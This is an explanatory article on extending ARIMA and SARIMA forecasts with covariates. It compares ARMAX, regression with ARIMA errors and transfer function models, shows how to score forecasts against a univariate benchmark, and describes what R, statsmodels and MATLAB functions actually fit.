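# Adding outside indicators to ARIMA forecasts: regression with ARIMA errors and multivariate models

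## What do ARIMA and SARIMA models use to make a forecast?

Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models forecast a time series, a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, from its own past. Forecasters use them for quantities such as employment, exports and drug sales. Seasonal ARIMA (SARIMA) models add terms for patterns that repeat each year. The series being forecast is the target, $y$, and any other series that might help predict it is a covariate, $x$. For example, if the target is job openings, covariates could include the unemployment rate and the number of online job postings. ARIMA and SARIMA equations contain no covariates, so a forecaster who wants to use one has to extend the equation or choose another kind of model. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends a good deal on how well the plain models already predict the target from its history.

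Nau (2014), in *Introduction to ARIMA models*, traces the ideas behind ARIMA models to filtering methods that Norbert Wiener and other electrical engineers developed in the 1930s and 1940s. In the 1970s the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins developed a systematic way to apply these ideas to business and economic data, which is why people still speak of "Box-Jenkins" models.

### Lags, innovations and differencing

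$y_t$ is the target's value in period $t$. A lag is an earlier value. In monthly data, $y_{t-1}$ is last month's figure and $y_{t-12}$ is the figure for the same month last year. The innovation, $\varepsilon_t$, is the part of $y_t$ that the model cannot predict from the past. The models assume that the innovations are white noise, which means they average zero, have constant variance and are uncorrelated over time.

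Coefficients estimated from past data are useful only if the series keeps behaving in much the same way. This requirement is formally called stationarity. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not change over time. A series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is therefore not stationary. Cycles of irregular length do not make a series non-stationary, so the annual number of lynx furs traded in Canada counts as stationary despite its large swings.

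Most economic series are not stationary as published. Many behave as though they had no fixed mean, according to the chapter *Linear Nonstationary Models* in Box and Jenkins's textbook, which handles this by assuming that some suitable difference of the series is stationary. Differencing replaces a series with its changes. A first difference is $y_t - y_{t-1}$, and a seasonal difference in monthly data is $y_t - y_{t-12}$. Google's share price, for example, wandered during 2015, but its daily changes looked like white noise.

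The backshift operator $B$ makes this easier to write. It moves a series back one period, so $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^{12}y_t = y_{t-12}$, and a first difference becomes $(1-B)y_t$. Expressions in $B$ multiply like ordinary algebra. Taking both a seasonal and a first difference gives

$$(1-B)(1-B^{12})y_t = y_t - y_{t-1} - y_{t-12} + y_{t-13},$$

which is this month's change minus the change in the same month a year ago. The order of the two operations makes no difference to the result. Differencing steadies the level of a series but not its variance, for which analysts often take logarithms first. OTexts also advises against differencing more than necessary, because each unneeded difference creates autocorrelation that was not in the data.

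### From AR and MA to SARIMA

An autoregressive model of order $p$, or AR($p$), is a regression of the series on its own last $p$ values:

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t.$$

With one lag and a coefficient $\phi_1$ between 0 and 1, the series moves back towards its mean after each disturbance, more slowly the closer $\phi_1$ is to 1. If $\phi_1=1$ and $c=0$, the series is a random walk, and the best forecast is the last observed value.

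A moving average model of order $q$, MA($q$), uses past innovations instead:

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}.$$

A surprise in one month then affects the next $q$ months and disappears. (The name is unfortunate: this has nothing to do with smoothing a series by averaging neighbouring values.) Nobody observes the innovations, so it may look as if some second source of information has entered here. It hasn't. Under a condition called invertibility, which for an MA(1) with no constant means $|\theta_1| < 1$, one can recover each innovation from current and past values of the series:

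$$\varepsilon_t = y_t - \theta_1 y_{t-1} + \theta_1^2 y_{t-2} - \dots$$

Past innovations are therefore another way of writing the target's past.

ARIMA($p,d,q$) puts the pieces together. The AR part has $p$ lags, the I (for "integrated", the reverse of differencing) says that the analyst differenced the series $d$ times, and the MA part has $q$ past innovations:

$$(1-\phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p)(1-B)^d y_t = c + (1+\theta_1 B + \dots + \theta_q B^q)\varepsilon_t.$$

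The choice of $d$ matters most for long-range forecasts. With $d=0$, the forecasts return to the mean and their uncertainty levels off, while with $d=1$ the uncertainty keeps growing.

SARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$ adds a seasonal version of each of ARIMA's three parts at lag $m$, which is 12 for monthly data: $P$ autoregressive terms, $D$ differences and $Q$ moving average terms. The seasonal factors multiply the non-seasonal ones. OTexts fits such a model to US employment in leisure and hospitality from January 2001 to September 2019. The series needed one seasonal and one first difference, and an automatic search over the remaining orders selected ARIMA$(2,1,0)(1,1,1)_{12}$.

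A simpler seasonal model, SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$, shows what the compact notation contains. In backshift form it is

$$(1-B)(1-B^{12})y_t = (1+\theta B)(1+\Theta B^{12})\varepsilon_t.$$

Multiplying out both sides and moving everything except $y_t$ to the right gives

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + y_{t-12} - y_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\varepsilon_{t-1} + \Theta\varepsilon_{t-12} + \theta\Theta\varepsilon_{t-13}.$$

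Apart from the current innovation, the right-hand side holds three past values and three past innovations of the target, and nothing else. Forecasters call this the airline model, because Box and Jenkins made it popular with a series of monthly airline passenger numbers. (Some books, Cryer and Chan's among them, write the moving average terms with minus signs, so that the reported $\theta$ and $\Theta$ change sign.)

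Cryer and Chan's chapter *Seasonal Models* fits the airline model to monthly carbon dioxide levels at Alert, in the Canadian Arctic, from 1994 to 2004. When the moving-average terms are written with plus signs, the estimates are $\theta = -0.58$ and $\Theta = -0.82$. The forecast for January 2005 starts with the December 2004 level, adds the change from December 2003 to January 2004, and then corrects for three past forecast errors. December's error has the coefficient $-0.58$, so if December was one unit above its forecast, only 0.42 of that unit carries over to January. The equation leaves out plant growth and fuel burning, which drive the series, yet the remaining errors show almost no pattern that could be used to improve forecasts based only on the series' past.

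### A worked forecast

Every model in the ARIMA family produces forecasts the same way. The forecaster shifts the equation forward to the target period, then replaces each future innovation with zero, each future value of $y$ on the right-hand side with the model's own forecast, and each past innovation with its calculated residual. The forecaster then repeats these steps for the next period.

Take an invented monthly series of job openings with a mean of 7.0 million, an AR coefficient of 0.8 and innovations with a standard deviation of 0.25 million:

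$$y_t = 7.0 + 0.8\,(y_{t-1} - 7.0) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The latest value is 7.7, which is 0.7 above the mean. Each further month ahead keeps 80% of the remaining gap.

| Months ahead | Calculation | Forecast (millions) | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 + 0.8 × 0.7 | 7.56 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7.0 + 0.8² × 0.7 | 7.45 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 7.0 + 0.8³ × 0.7 | 7.36 | 0.36 |

The values in the last column grow because each extra month adds another innovation to the forecast error. One month ahead, the error is a single innovation. Two months ahead, it is the second month's innovation plus 0.8 times the first month's, with a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{1+0.8^2} = 0.32$. A third month adds $0.8^4$ under the square root. Far ahead, the forecast is the mean of the series, and the standard deviation of the error levels off at 0.42, the standard deviation of the series itself.

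If the innovations are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for the first month is $7.56 \pm 1.96 \times 0.25$, or about 7.07 to 8.05 million. According to OTexts, such intervals tend to be too narrow in practice because the calculation ignores uncertainty in the estimated coefficients and the choice of model.

The forecast used one number from the data, 7.7, and coefficients that in a real case would also come from the series' past. If employers had cut their online postings by a third in the past week, the forecast would still be 7.56 until the openings figures themselves changed. This is because a "pure" ARIMA model, as defined in *Forecasting Process Details*, a guide to SAS's statistical software, is a linear combination of a series' own past values and past errors. The model estimates the expected future of the target given the target's own history (strictly, the best linear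 estimate, which is the same thing when the innovations are normal). Adding a covariate turns it into a different model, such as a regression with ARIMA errors or an ARMAX model.

### What the target's history already contains

It does not follow that an ARIMA forecast misses everything that outside forces do to the target. Those forces shaped the history, and some of their effect is still there to exploit. A small invented system makes the point. Let the target depend on last month's covariate and on nothing else, and let the covariate be persistent:

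$$y_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + v_t,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are unrelated white noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. The target's past does not appear in its own equation at all. Now multiply the first equation by $(1-0.8B)$. Since $(1-0.8B)x_{t-1}$ is just $v_{t-1}$, the covariate drops out:

$$y_t - 0.8\,y_{t-1} = u_t - 0.8\,u_{t-1} + 0.5\,v_{t-1}.$$

The right-hand side has correlation with its own past at lag one and no further, which is exactly the pattern of an MA(1). Matching its variance (1.89) and its covariance at lag one ($-0.8$) gives the equivalent form

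$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - 0.55\,\varepsilon_{t-1},$$

with innovations whose standard deviation is 1.20. The 0.8 was the covariate's persistence, and it has become the target's autoregressive coefficient.

Forecasting from the mean of $y$ alone would give one-month errors with a standard deviation of 1.30. Using the target's history reduces this to 1.20, and adding the covariate $x$ reduces it to 1.00. The covariate helps here because it moves a month before the target. If $x$ and $y$ moved in the same month with almost no noise between them, a forecaster could work out the latest $x$ from the latest $y$, so the covariate would add almost nothing even though the two series tracked each other closely.

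The algebra also works for larger systems. Zellner and Palm (1974), in *Time series analysis and simultaneous equation econometric models*, start with several variables that together follow a multivariate ARMA process. They note, crediting the statistician Maurice Quenouille, that one can often solve for the process of each variable alone, and that the resulting "final equations" (the economist Jan Tinbergen's term) have ARMA form. Wallis (1977), in *Multiple Time Series Analysis and the Final Form of Econometric Models*, accordingly treats univariate ARMA models as a form of solution of the larger system. A structural model of the labour market and a plain ARMA model of job openings may therefore both be correct for the same data.

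Cubadda, Hecq and Palm (2009), in *Studying co-movements in large multivariate data prior to multivariate modelling*, set out the derivation for a vector autoregression (VAR), a system that forecasts each of $n$ series from the last $p$ values of all of them. In matrix form the system is $\Phi(B)z_t = \varepsilon_t$, where $z_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are now lists of $n$ values. Multiplying both sides by the adjoint of the matrix $\Phi(B)$ leaves

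$$\det[\Phi(B)]\,z_t = \Phi(B)^{\text{adj}}\,\varepsilon_t.$$

The determinant is a single polynomial in $B$, so each series' equation has only its own lags on the left, with the same autoregressive coefficients as all the others. The right side is a sum of moving averages, which is itself a moving average, so each series is at most an ARMA$(np, (n-1)p)$. Because of the moving average part, dropping series from a VAR generally leaves a model that is not a VAR, whereas the wider class of vector ARMA models is closed under this operation, as Düker, Matteson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vector AutoRegressive Moving Average Models*.

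Four series with two lags imply univariate models as large as ARMA(8,6), but nobody finds such large models in economic data, where two or three coefficients are usually enough. Cubadda and colleagues report two explanations from Wallis: factors common to the autoregressive and moving-average sides may cancel, and many of the remaining coefficients may be too close to zero to detect. They add a third explanation, that economic series share cycles. If a single common cycle drives all four series, the bound falls from ARMA(8,6) to ARMA(2,2). I see nothing here that supports adding a covariate, because a target that shares its cycle with the other series already contains much of the information about that cycle.

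One can partly calculate how much a covariate could improve on an ARMA forecast. *R2 bounds for predictive models* (Mitchell, Robertson and Wright, 2018) covers the case where a stationary linear system with serially uncorrelated shocks generated the target. It gives limits on the one-step-ahead forecast error of someone who knew the system's true state. The standard deviation of that error can be no larger than the ARMA model's, because extra information cannot make an efficient forecast worse. The lower limit depends on the moving average coefficients. For an ARMA(1,1), it is $|\theta|$ times the standard deviation of the ARMA model's error. In the invented system, the lower limit is 0.55 × 1.20 = 0.66 and the upper limit is 1.20, and the true figure of 1.00 lies between them. With $\theta = -0.9$, even perfect covariates could cut the error by no more than a tenth. For a pure AR(1), such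 as the job openings example, $\theta$ is zero, so the lower limit is zero and does not restrict how much covariates could help.

These limits apply to a forecaster who knows the true coefficients, and real covariates measure the system's state only imperfectly. Mitchell and colleagues call a covariate redundant if it adds no information about that state beyond what the target's history provides, which is the hypothesis that Granger causality tests examine. A covariate can improve a one-step forecast only to the extent that it predicts the target's innovations, and a high correlation with the target is not evidence that it does.

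### The univariate benchmark and how to score against it

Box and Jenkins's method became a standard benchmark partly because it needs only one series and usually a handful of coefficients. It also has a fixed routine, which is to difference the series, choose the orders, estimate the coefficients, check that the residuals look like white noise, and forecast. Software now does most of this automatically. The benchmark has also been hard to beat. Mitchell and colleagues describe a long-standing puzzle, going back at least to work by Charles Nelson in 1972, that it has been difficult to forecast economic series consistently better with multivariate models of many kinds than with univariate ones.

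Comparisons of this sort need a measure of error. The forecast horizon, $h$, is the number of periods between the last observation and the period that the forecast is for. If $e_t$ is the actual value minus the forecast, the two commonest measures are the root mean squared error and the mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{mean}(e_t^2)}, \qquad \text{MAPE} = \text{mean}\left(\left|100\,e_t / y_t\right|\right).$$

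Suppose job openings in the worked example turned out to be 7.50, 7.60 and 7.20 million. The errors are −0.06, 0.15 and −0.16, so the RMSE is 0.13 million and the MAPE is 1.7%. RMSE is in the units of the data and gives large misses extra weight. According to *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, an earlier edition of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's text, the forecast that minimises RMSE is the mean, so RMSE suits ARIMA models. MAPE has no units, so it can be used to compare series of different sizes, but *Forecast Evaluation Methods* warns against it for data on a scale that includes zero or negative numbers, as most series of monthly changes do.

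The errors should come from data that was not used to fit the model. A fixed-origin test splits the series once, fits the model to the earlier part and forecasts the rest. OTexts does this with Australian sales of corticosteroid drugs, fitting sixteen seasonal ARIMA models to data up to June 2006 and forecasting the next two years. The RMSEs range only from 0.0619 to 0.0668, so the exact choice of orders mattered little. The results of a fixed-origin test depend on a single split date. An outlier or a sudden shift in level near that date can make a poor model look better than a good one, according to documentation from the R Project, which maintains the statistical language R.

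A rolling-origin test repeatedly moves the forecast date forward and makes a new forecast from the data up to that date, which yields many errors at each horizon. OTexts uses one to compare ARIMA with exponential smoothing, another univariate method that tracks a series' level and trend, on Australia's annual population. One year ahead, ARIMA had an RMSE of 0.194 million against 0.077 million for exponential smoothing. The gap in MAPE was much narrower, 0.51% against 0.33%, which suggests that ARIMA's RMSE was high mostly because of a few large errors. ARIMA is not always the strongest univariate benchmark, so a covariate model that is more accurate than ARIMA may still be less accurate than a simpler method.

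## How can a covariate be added to an ARIMA model?

There are three common ways to add a covariate to an ARIMA model while keeping a single equation for the target. Their equations look similar, and textbooks and software often mix up their names. The difference matters because a coefficient of 2 can mean an effect that ends within the month in one form and the start of a lasting effect in another.

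### The three equations

Rob Hyndman compared the forms in *The ARIMAX model muddle*, a 2010 post on the blog Research tips. The versions below have one covariate and no constant, and they assume both series are stationary. The plain ARMA model is $\phi(B)y_t = \theta(B)\varepsilon_t$, where $\phi(B)$ and $\theta(B)$ are the autoregressive and moving average polynomials in the ARIMA equation.

An ARMAX model (the X stands for "exogenous") puts the covariate on the right-hand side, beside the target's own lags:

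$$y_t = \beta x_t + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q\varepsilon_{t-q}.$$

A regression with ARMA errors regresses the target on the covariate and lets the leftover part, $n_t$, follow an ARMA model:

$$y_t = \beta x_t + n_t, \qquad \phi(B)\,n_t = \theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

A transfer function model, which Box and Jenkins popularised, gives the covariate two polynomials of its own:

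$$y_t = \frac{\beta(B)}{v(B)}\,x_t + \frac{\theta(B)}{\phi(B)}\,\varepsilon_t.$$

Dividing by a polynomial in $B$ is shorthand for an infinite weighted sum of lags. For example, $1/(1-0.5B)$ means $1 + 0.5B + 0.25B^2 + \dots$, so applying it to $x_t$ gives $x_t + 0.5x_{t-1} + 0.25x_{t-2} + \dots$. The numerator $\beta(B)$ sets how the effect begins, including any delay, and the denominator $v(B)$ sets how it dies away.

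The other two forms are special cases. Dividing the ARMAX equation by $\phi(B)$ gives

$$y_t = \frac{\beta}{\phi(B)}\,x_t + \frac{\theta(B)}{\phi(B)}\,\varepsilon_t,$$

which is a transfer function with $\beta(B)=\beta$ and $v(B)=\phi(B)$. The regression with ARMA errors is

$$y_t = \beta x_t + \frac{\theta(B)}{\phi(B)}\,\varepsilon_t,$$

which is a transfer function with $\beta(B)=\beta$ and $v(B)=1$. The noise term is the same in all three, so they differ only in how the covariate acts. ARMAX makes its effect fade at the same rate as the noise, the regression makes it stop at once, and the transfer function lets the data choose. (To get ARIMA errors, replace $\phi(B)$ in the noise term with $\phi(B)(1-B)^d$, which amounts to differencing both the target and the covariate.)

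### What the coefficient means

Suppose $y$ is job openings in thousands, measured from their mean, with a covariate coefficient of 2, an AR coefficient of 0.5 and no moving average terms. The ARMAX model is

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 2x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

and the regression with AR(1) errors is

$$y_t = 2x_t + n_t, \qquad n_t = 0.5\,n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Suppose both models start at zero, the innovations are zero and $x$ rises permanently by one unit. In the ARMAX model, openings are 2 higher in the first month, $0.5\times2+2=3$ higher in the second and $0.5\times3+2=3.5$ higher in the third. The increase approaches 4, where it stays constant because $0.5\times4+2=4$. In the regression, openings are 2 higher every month, because the 0.5 applies only to $n_t$, which $x$ does not affect. The table adds a transfer function with $\beta(B)=2$ and $v(B)=1-0.8B$, in which the effect of $x$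 fades more slowly than the noise.

| Model | Permanent rise in $x$: months 1, 2, 3 | Long run | One-month rise in $x$: months 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with AR(1) errors | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 0 |
| ARMAX | 2, 3, 3.5 | 4 | 2, 1, 0.5 |
| Transfer function | 2, 3.6, 4.88 | 10 | 2, 1.6, 1.28 |

Engineers call the response to a one-period rise in the covariate the impulse response and the response to a permanent rise the step response. Pollock's *Transfer Functions* shows that the step response in each period is the running total of the impulse response, and that for an ARMAX model with one lag it converges to the long-run multiplier $\beta/(1-\phi)$, which here is $2/0.5=4$.

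In the regression, $\beta$ is the effect of a one-unit rise in $x$. In the ARMAX model, it is the effect in the first month only, or equivalently the effect with last month's target held fixed. The total effect also depends on the AR coefficient. With $\beta=2$ and an AR coefficient of 0.9, a permanent one-unit rise in $x$ would eventually raise openings by 20.

The right pattern depends on how the covariate affects the target. Win Vector's *ARMAX Offerings Remain a Muddle* (2024) uses the example of a car park. A concert fills spaces for one night and has no effect on the next day's numbers, which suits a regression with autoregressive errors. A marketing campaign recruits regular customers who keep coming back, so its effect carries into later days through the lagged target, as in ARMAX. Job openings could behave either way. If half of one month's vacancies are still open the next month,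 and a surge in orders leads employers to advertise 2,000 extra posts, about 1,000 of those posts would still be open a month later. A calendar quirk that distorts one month's count would have no effect on the next month's.

*Dynamic regression* (Hamaker and Mulder, 2026) describes two situations in which the choice between the regression and ARMAX forms makes no difference. The first is when the model has no autoregressive terms, because nothing then carries the covariate's effect forward. The second is when the covariate is time or a polynomial in time. For example, with an AR coefficient of 0.5, a trend of 2 per month in the regression form is the same model as an ARMAX trend coefficient of 1 with a suitably adjusted constant. The two forms make identical forecasts even though their reported trend coefficients differ by a factor of two.

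### The common-factor restriction

The two-line notation for a regression with AR(1) errors hides some lags. Since $n_t = y_t - \beta x_t$, substituting this into $n_t = \phi n_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$ gives

$$y_t = \phi y_{t-1} + \beta x_t - \phi\beta x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

With the numbers above, this becomes $y_t = 0.5y_{t-1} + 2x_t - x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. If $x$ rises by one unit for one month, $y$ rises by 2 that month. Half of that rise would carry over to the next month through the lagged target, but the term $-x_{t-1}$ cancels it.

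Now compare an equation whose three coefficients are all free:

$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + b_0 x_t + b_1 x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

The regression with AR(1) errors is the case $b_1 = -a\,b_0$. Econometricians call this the common-factor restriction, because when it holds the equation becomes

$$(1-aB)\,y_t = b_0(1-aB)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

with the same factor on both sides. The ARMAX model with no lagged covariate is the case $b_1=0$. The data may therefore favour the regression, the ARMAX model or neither.

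Richer error models work the same way but impose more restrictions. MathWorks' *Alternative ARIMA Model Representations*, part of the documentation for MATLAB, starts with $y_t = 0.2 + 0.5x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ has AR coefficients 0.8 and −0.4 and an MA coefficient of 0.3. Multiplying out gives

$$y_t = 0.12 + 0.5x_t - 0.4x_{t-1} + 0.2x_{t-2} + 0.8y_{t-1} - 0.4y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t + 0.3\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

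The three coefficients on $x$ all come from the number 0.5 and the AR coefficients. An ARMAX model that allows lagged covariates can therefore reproduce any regression with ARMA errors, but software that estimates the three coefficients freely has to fit more parameters to the same data.

The restriction is plausible when the target's persistence comes from forces unrelated to the covariate, as with the concert or the calendar quirk, but not when the covariate feeds into the same slow-moving stock as the other influences on the target. Denis Sargan proposed a likelihood-ratio test for the restriction in 1964. The analyst fits the equation with and without the restriction, and the test statistic is twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods. With one covariate and one lag, the analyst rejects the restriction at the 5% level in large samples if the statistic exceeds 3.84.

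Many analysts skip the test and, when they find autocorrelated residuals in an ordinary regression, add an AR(1) error and treat the problem as solved. McGuirk and Spanos (2004), in *Revisiting Error Autocorrelation Correction*, object that autocorrelated residuals show only that something is wrong with the regression, and that an AR(1) error is one of many possible causes. They also show that the usual version of the model, in which the covariate is uncorrelated with the errors at every date, implies that the target's past does not help to predict the covariate ($y$ does not Granger-cause $x$). That would be a strong assumption for job openings and unemployment, since a fall in openings may well show up in later unemployment.

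Their simulations used 10,000 samples at each of three lengths, 25, 50 and 100 observations. In one experiment, the restriction was false and the true coefficient on a covariate was 0.455. With 100 observations, the regression with AR(1) errors gave an average estimate of −0.27, which has the wrong sign. In another experiment, the restriction was true, and dropping it raised the standard deviation of the estimate only from 0.078 to 0.080. These results concern coefficients rather than forecasts, but they are a good argument for fitting the free equation before imposing the restriction.

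The restriction is hard to test accurately. In samples of 100 observations where the restriction was true, an approximate F-test rejected it 25% of the time and the likelihood-ratio test rejected it 0.2% of the time, though both should have done so 5% of the time. McGuirk and Spanos recommend testing whether the target's past helps predict the covariates instead. That test had a rejection rate of 7% and also detected false restrictions most reliably.

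I would not rely only on the test for feedback, because it does not test the restriction itself. In the experiments where the restriction was false, the covariates responded strongly to the target's previous value, so there was strong feedback to detect. In the ARMAX example above, the restriction would be false even if $y$ had no effect on $x$, because $b_1$ is 0 and not −1. A test for feedback would miss this however long the series was.

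### Which form forecasts best?

Hyndman prefers regression with ARMA errors because the covariate's coefficient has its usual meaning. For forecasting, he wrote in Research tips that there is "not much to choose between the models". MathWorks gives much the same advice, but it cites Hyndman's post, and neither page reports a forecasting comparison.

A simulation in *SARIMAX and ARIMA*, part of the documentation for the Python statistics library statsmodels, gives some idea of when this holds. The data came from a regression with AR(1) errors. The covariate was white noise with variance 1 and a coefficient of 3, and the errors had an AR coefficient of 0.8 and innovations of variance 1. Fitting the lagged-target form to 5,000 observations gave a covariate coefficient of 3.03, close to the true value, but an AR coefficient of 0.18 instead of 0.80. The AR coefficient was too low because only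 the error part of last month's target persists, while the lagged-target form applies one coefficient to the whole target.

We can calculate how this affects forecasts. The AR(1) errors have variance $1/(1-0.8^2) = 2.78$ and the target has variance $9 + 2.78 = 11.78$. The best coefficient on the lagged target is then $0.8\times2.78/11.78 = 0.19$, close to what the simulation found. The one-step forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.54, compared with 1.00 for the correct form. This large gap assumes the forecaster knows $x_t$ in advance. If $x_t$ is unknown, both models have the same extra uncertainty and the standard deviations become 3.37 and 3.16, a difference of only 7%. Adding $x_{t-1}$ to the lagged-target equation removes the gap, because the equation then contains the correct model. Hyndman's judgement seems fair for models with enough lags, but less so for a choice between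 the two simplest versions when the covariate's future values are known.

The best argument for ARMAX is that the covariate and the unexplained shocks sometimes work through the same mechanism. Pollock (1989), in *Lagged Dependent Variables Distributed Lags and Autoregressive Residuals*, gives the example of testing an aircraft for flutter in flight. The control surfaces shake the structure deliberately, turbulent air shakes it at random, and both kinds of vibration die away at rates that depend on that structure. In an old valve radio, by contrast, the broadcast signal and the noise from the heated valves arise separately and pass through different parts of the circuit, so there is no reason for them to have the same dynamics. Pollock thinks economists should assume their case is like the radio, and so use transfer functions, unless they have good reason not to.

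To show how much this mistake can distort the estimates, Pollock took a true relationship in which the covariate's effect kept 85% of its size each period, while the noise had an AR coefficient of −0.4. The true long-run multiplier was $1/(1-0.85)=6.67$. He then calculated what the equation with free coefficients on $y_{t-1}$, $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ would estimate from an unlimited amount of data. Because the equation uses one AR coefficient for both the effect and the noise, its estimate falls between the two true values. For a white-noise covariate, the coefficient was 0.13 and the estimated multiplier was 1.97. For a covariate with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the multiplier was 4.97, still a quarter too low. The example is plausible for labour-market data, because in the white-noise case the target's own ARMA model was almost the same as one that Clive Granger and Paul Newbold had fitted to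 changes in an index of help-wanted advertisements.

Pollock's example also shows that common-factor tests can mislead. Adding $y_{t-2}$ to the equation raised the estimated multiplier to 3.35, and an equation of the same order with a common factor imposed gave 3.37. A test comparing the two would probably accept the restriction, although both equations underestimate the long-run effect by half. A transfer function avoids this problem because its estimates of the covariate's effect remain consistent even if the noise model is wrong.

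The drawback is that the analyst has more orders to choose. Hyndman described Box and Jenkins's procedure for choosing them as "cumbersome and difficult" and recommended one from Alan Pankratz's 1991 textbook instead. It is simpler to keep regression with ARIMA errors and include several lags of the covariate, each with its own coefficient. The OTexts textbook chapter *Lagged predictors* does this for monthly requests for insurance quotations, considering advertising expenditure in the current month and the three months before. Four such coefficients could reproduce the first four terms of the ARMAX response above (2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25), which make up 3.75 of the eventual total of 4. For an effect that keeps 85% of its size each month, they would capture less than half of the total, and a transfer function would need far fewer coefficients.

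When theory does not determine which model to use, one can fit the candidates and compare them. Hamaker and Mulder describe someone who wants to know whether cycling improves his mood and suspects that the effect lasts into the next day. He compares a regression with only a same-day effect, a regression with lagged effects, an ARMAX model and a model with a transfer function. *Dynamic regression and “ARIMAX” models*, a teaching page, suggests the quicker check of fitting the regression with ARIMA errors and seeing whether adding past values of the target improves it.

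### What the software fits

The name of a function is a poor guide to its model. Current documentation gives the following picture.

| Software | Function | Model with a covariate |
|---|---|---|
| R | `arima()` | Regression with ARIMA errors |
| R, fable package | `ARIMA()` | Regression with ARIMA errors |
| R, TSA package | `arimax()` | Transfer function, through the `xtransf` argument |
| Python, statsmodels | `SARIMAX`, `ARIMA` | Regression with ARIMA errors, seasonal if specified |
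| Python, statsmodels | `AutoReg` | Lagged target plus covariate (ARMAX without MA terms) |
| MATLAB | `arima` | ARMAX |
| MATLAB | `regARIMA` | Regression with ARIMA errors |

When given covariates, R's built-in ARIMA function fits a linear regression with an ARMA model for the error term, according to R Documentation's *ARIMA Modelling of Time Series* (version 4.6.1). *Dynamic regression models*, a set of notes on Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, explains that adding covariates to the model formula in the fable package also gives a regression with ARIMA errors. The TSA package's `arimax` function, despite a name that suggests an ARMAX model, passes each covariate in `xtransf` through a filter with its own numerator and denominator, and takes covariates with a simple regression effect in a separate argument, `xreg` (R Documentation, *arimax {TSA}*).

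In Python, the X in `SARIMAX` is misleading, since statsmodels specifies a regression with SARIMA errors whenever the user supplies covariates. Win Vector described the lagged-target form as the popular one among Python users and found it in the PyFlux package, but neither `SARIMAX` nor `ARIMA` in statsmodels fits it. The two functions also report the constant differently. For one simulated series with an average of 9.77, `ARIMA` reported a constant of 9.77 and `SARIMAX` reported 1.99, although both describe the same model. `SARIMAX` treats the constant as a term in the autoregressive equation, so one has to divide it by $1-0.797$ to recover the mean, just as one divides an ARMAX coefficient by $1-\phi$ to get the long-run effect.

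MATLAB offers both forms under separate names and can convert a regression with ARIMA errors into the equivalent ARMAX model. "ARMAX" and "dynamic regression" each have more than one meaning. Win Vector traces a definition of ARMAX that allows lags of the covariate to a 1975 survey by Nicholls, Pagan and Terrell, whereas Hyndman's version has only the covariate's current value. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use "dynamic regression" for regression with ARIMA errors, while SAS's *Dynamic Regressor* uses it for transfer functions.

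A user who is still unsure which model a function fits can test it by fitting a model with one current covariate and at least one AR term, then making two forecasts. In the first forecast, $x$ is zero in every future month. In the second, $x$ is one in the first future month and zero after that. If the forecasts differ only in the first month, the function has fitted a regression with ARIMA errors. If the difference fades over several months, the covariate's effect is passing through the target's own lags or through a transfer function.

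## How is a regression with ARIMA errors fitted and checked?

Ordinary least squares is the quickest way to estimate the coefficients in $y_t = \beta_0 + \beta x_t + n_t$. It picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared $n_t$, which treats each $n_t$ as unrelated to the one before. In economic data, $n_t$ is usually correlated from month to month, so methods for fitting a regression with ARIMA errors instead minimise the sum of the squared innovations, $\varepsilon_t$, or do something very close to that.

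### What goes wrong with ordinary least squares

According to Penn State's *Time Series & Autocorrelation*, autocorrelated errors do not bias the least-squares coefficients as long as the covariate is unrelated to the errors, but they make the estimates less precise than they could be. In the statsmodels simulation described earlier, the covariate was white noise and the errors had an AR coefficient of 0.8. With $T$ observations, the variance of the least-squares estimate of $\beta$ is about $2.78/T$, compared with $0.61/T$ for an estimate that allows for the autocorrelation. Least squares would need more than four times as much data to be equally precise.

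The reported standard errors can also be far too small. If the covariate and the errors are both AR(1), with coefficients $\rho$ and $\phi$, the true variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1+\phi\rho}{1-\phi\rho}$$

times the variance that the software reports. With both coefficients at 0.8, the ratio is 4.6, so the standard error should be 2.1 times larger. A t-test at the 5% level would then find a relationship between unrelated series about 36% of the time. McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, simulated 10,000 such pairs at each of several lengths and got false positives in 34% of samples with 50 observations and 36% of those with 1,000. If the covariate is white noise, the ratio is 1 and the standard errors are about right, but few economic indicators are white noise.

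After a least-squares fit, the AICc, a score for comparing models, is also no longer a good guide to which model will forecast best, according to *Estimation*, from an earlier edition of the OTexts textbook. The forecasts also leave out the part of next month's error that can be predicted from this month's. In the simulation above, if the next value of $x$ is known, the one-month forecast error has a standard deviation of 1.67 under ordinary regression and 1.00 after modelling $n_t$.

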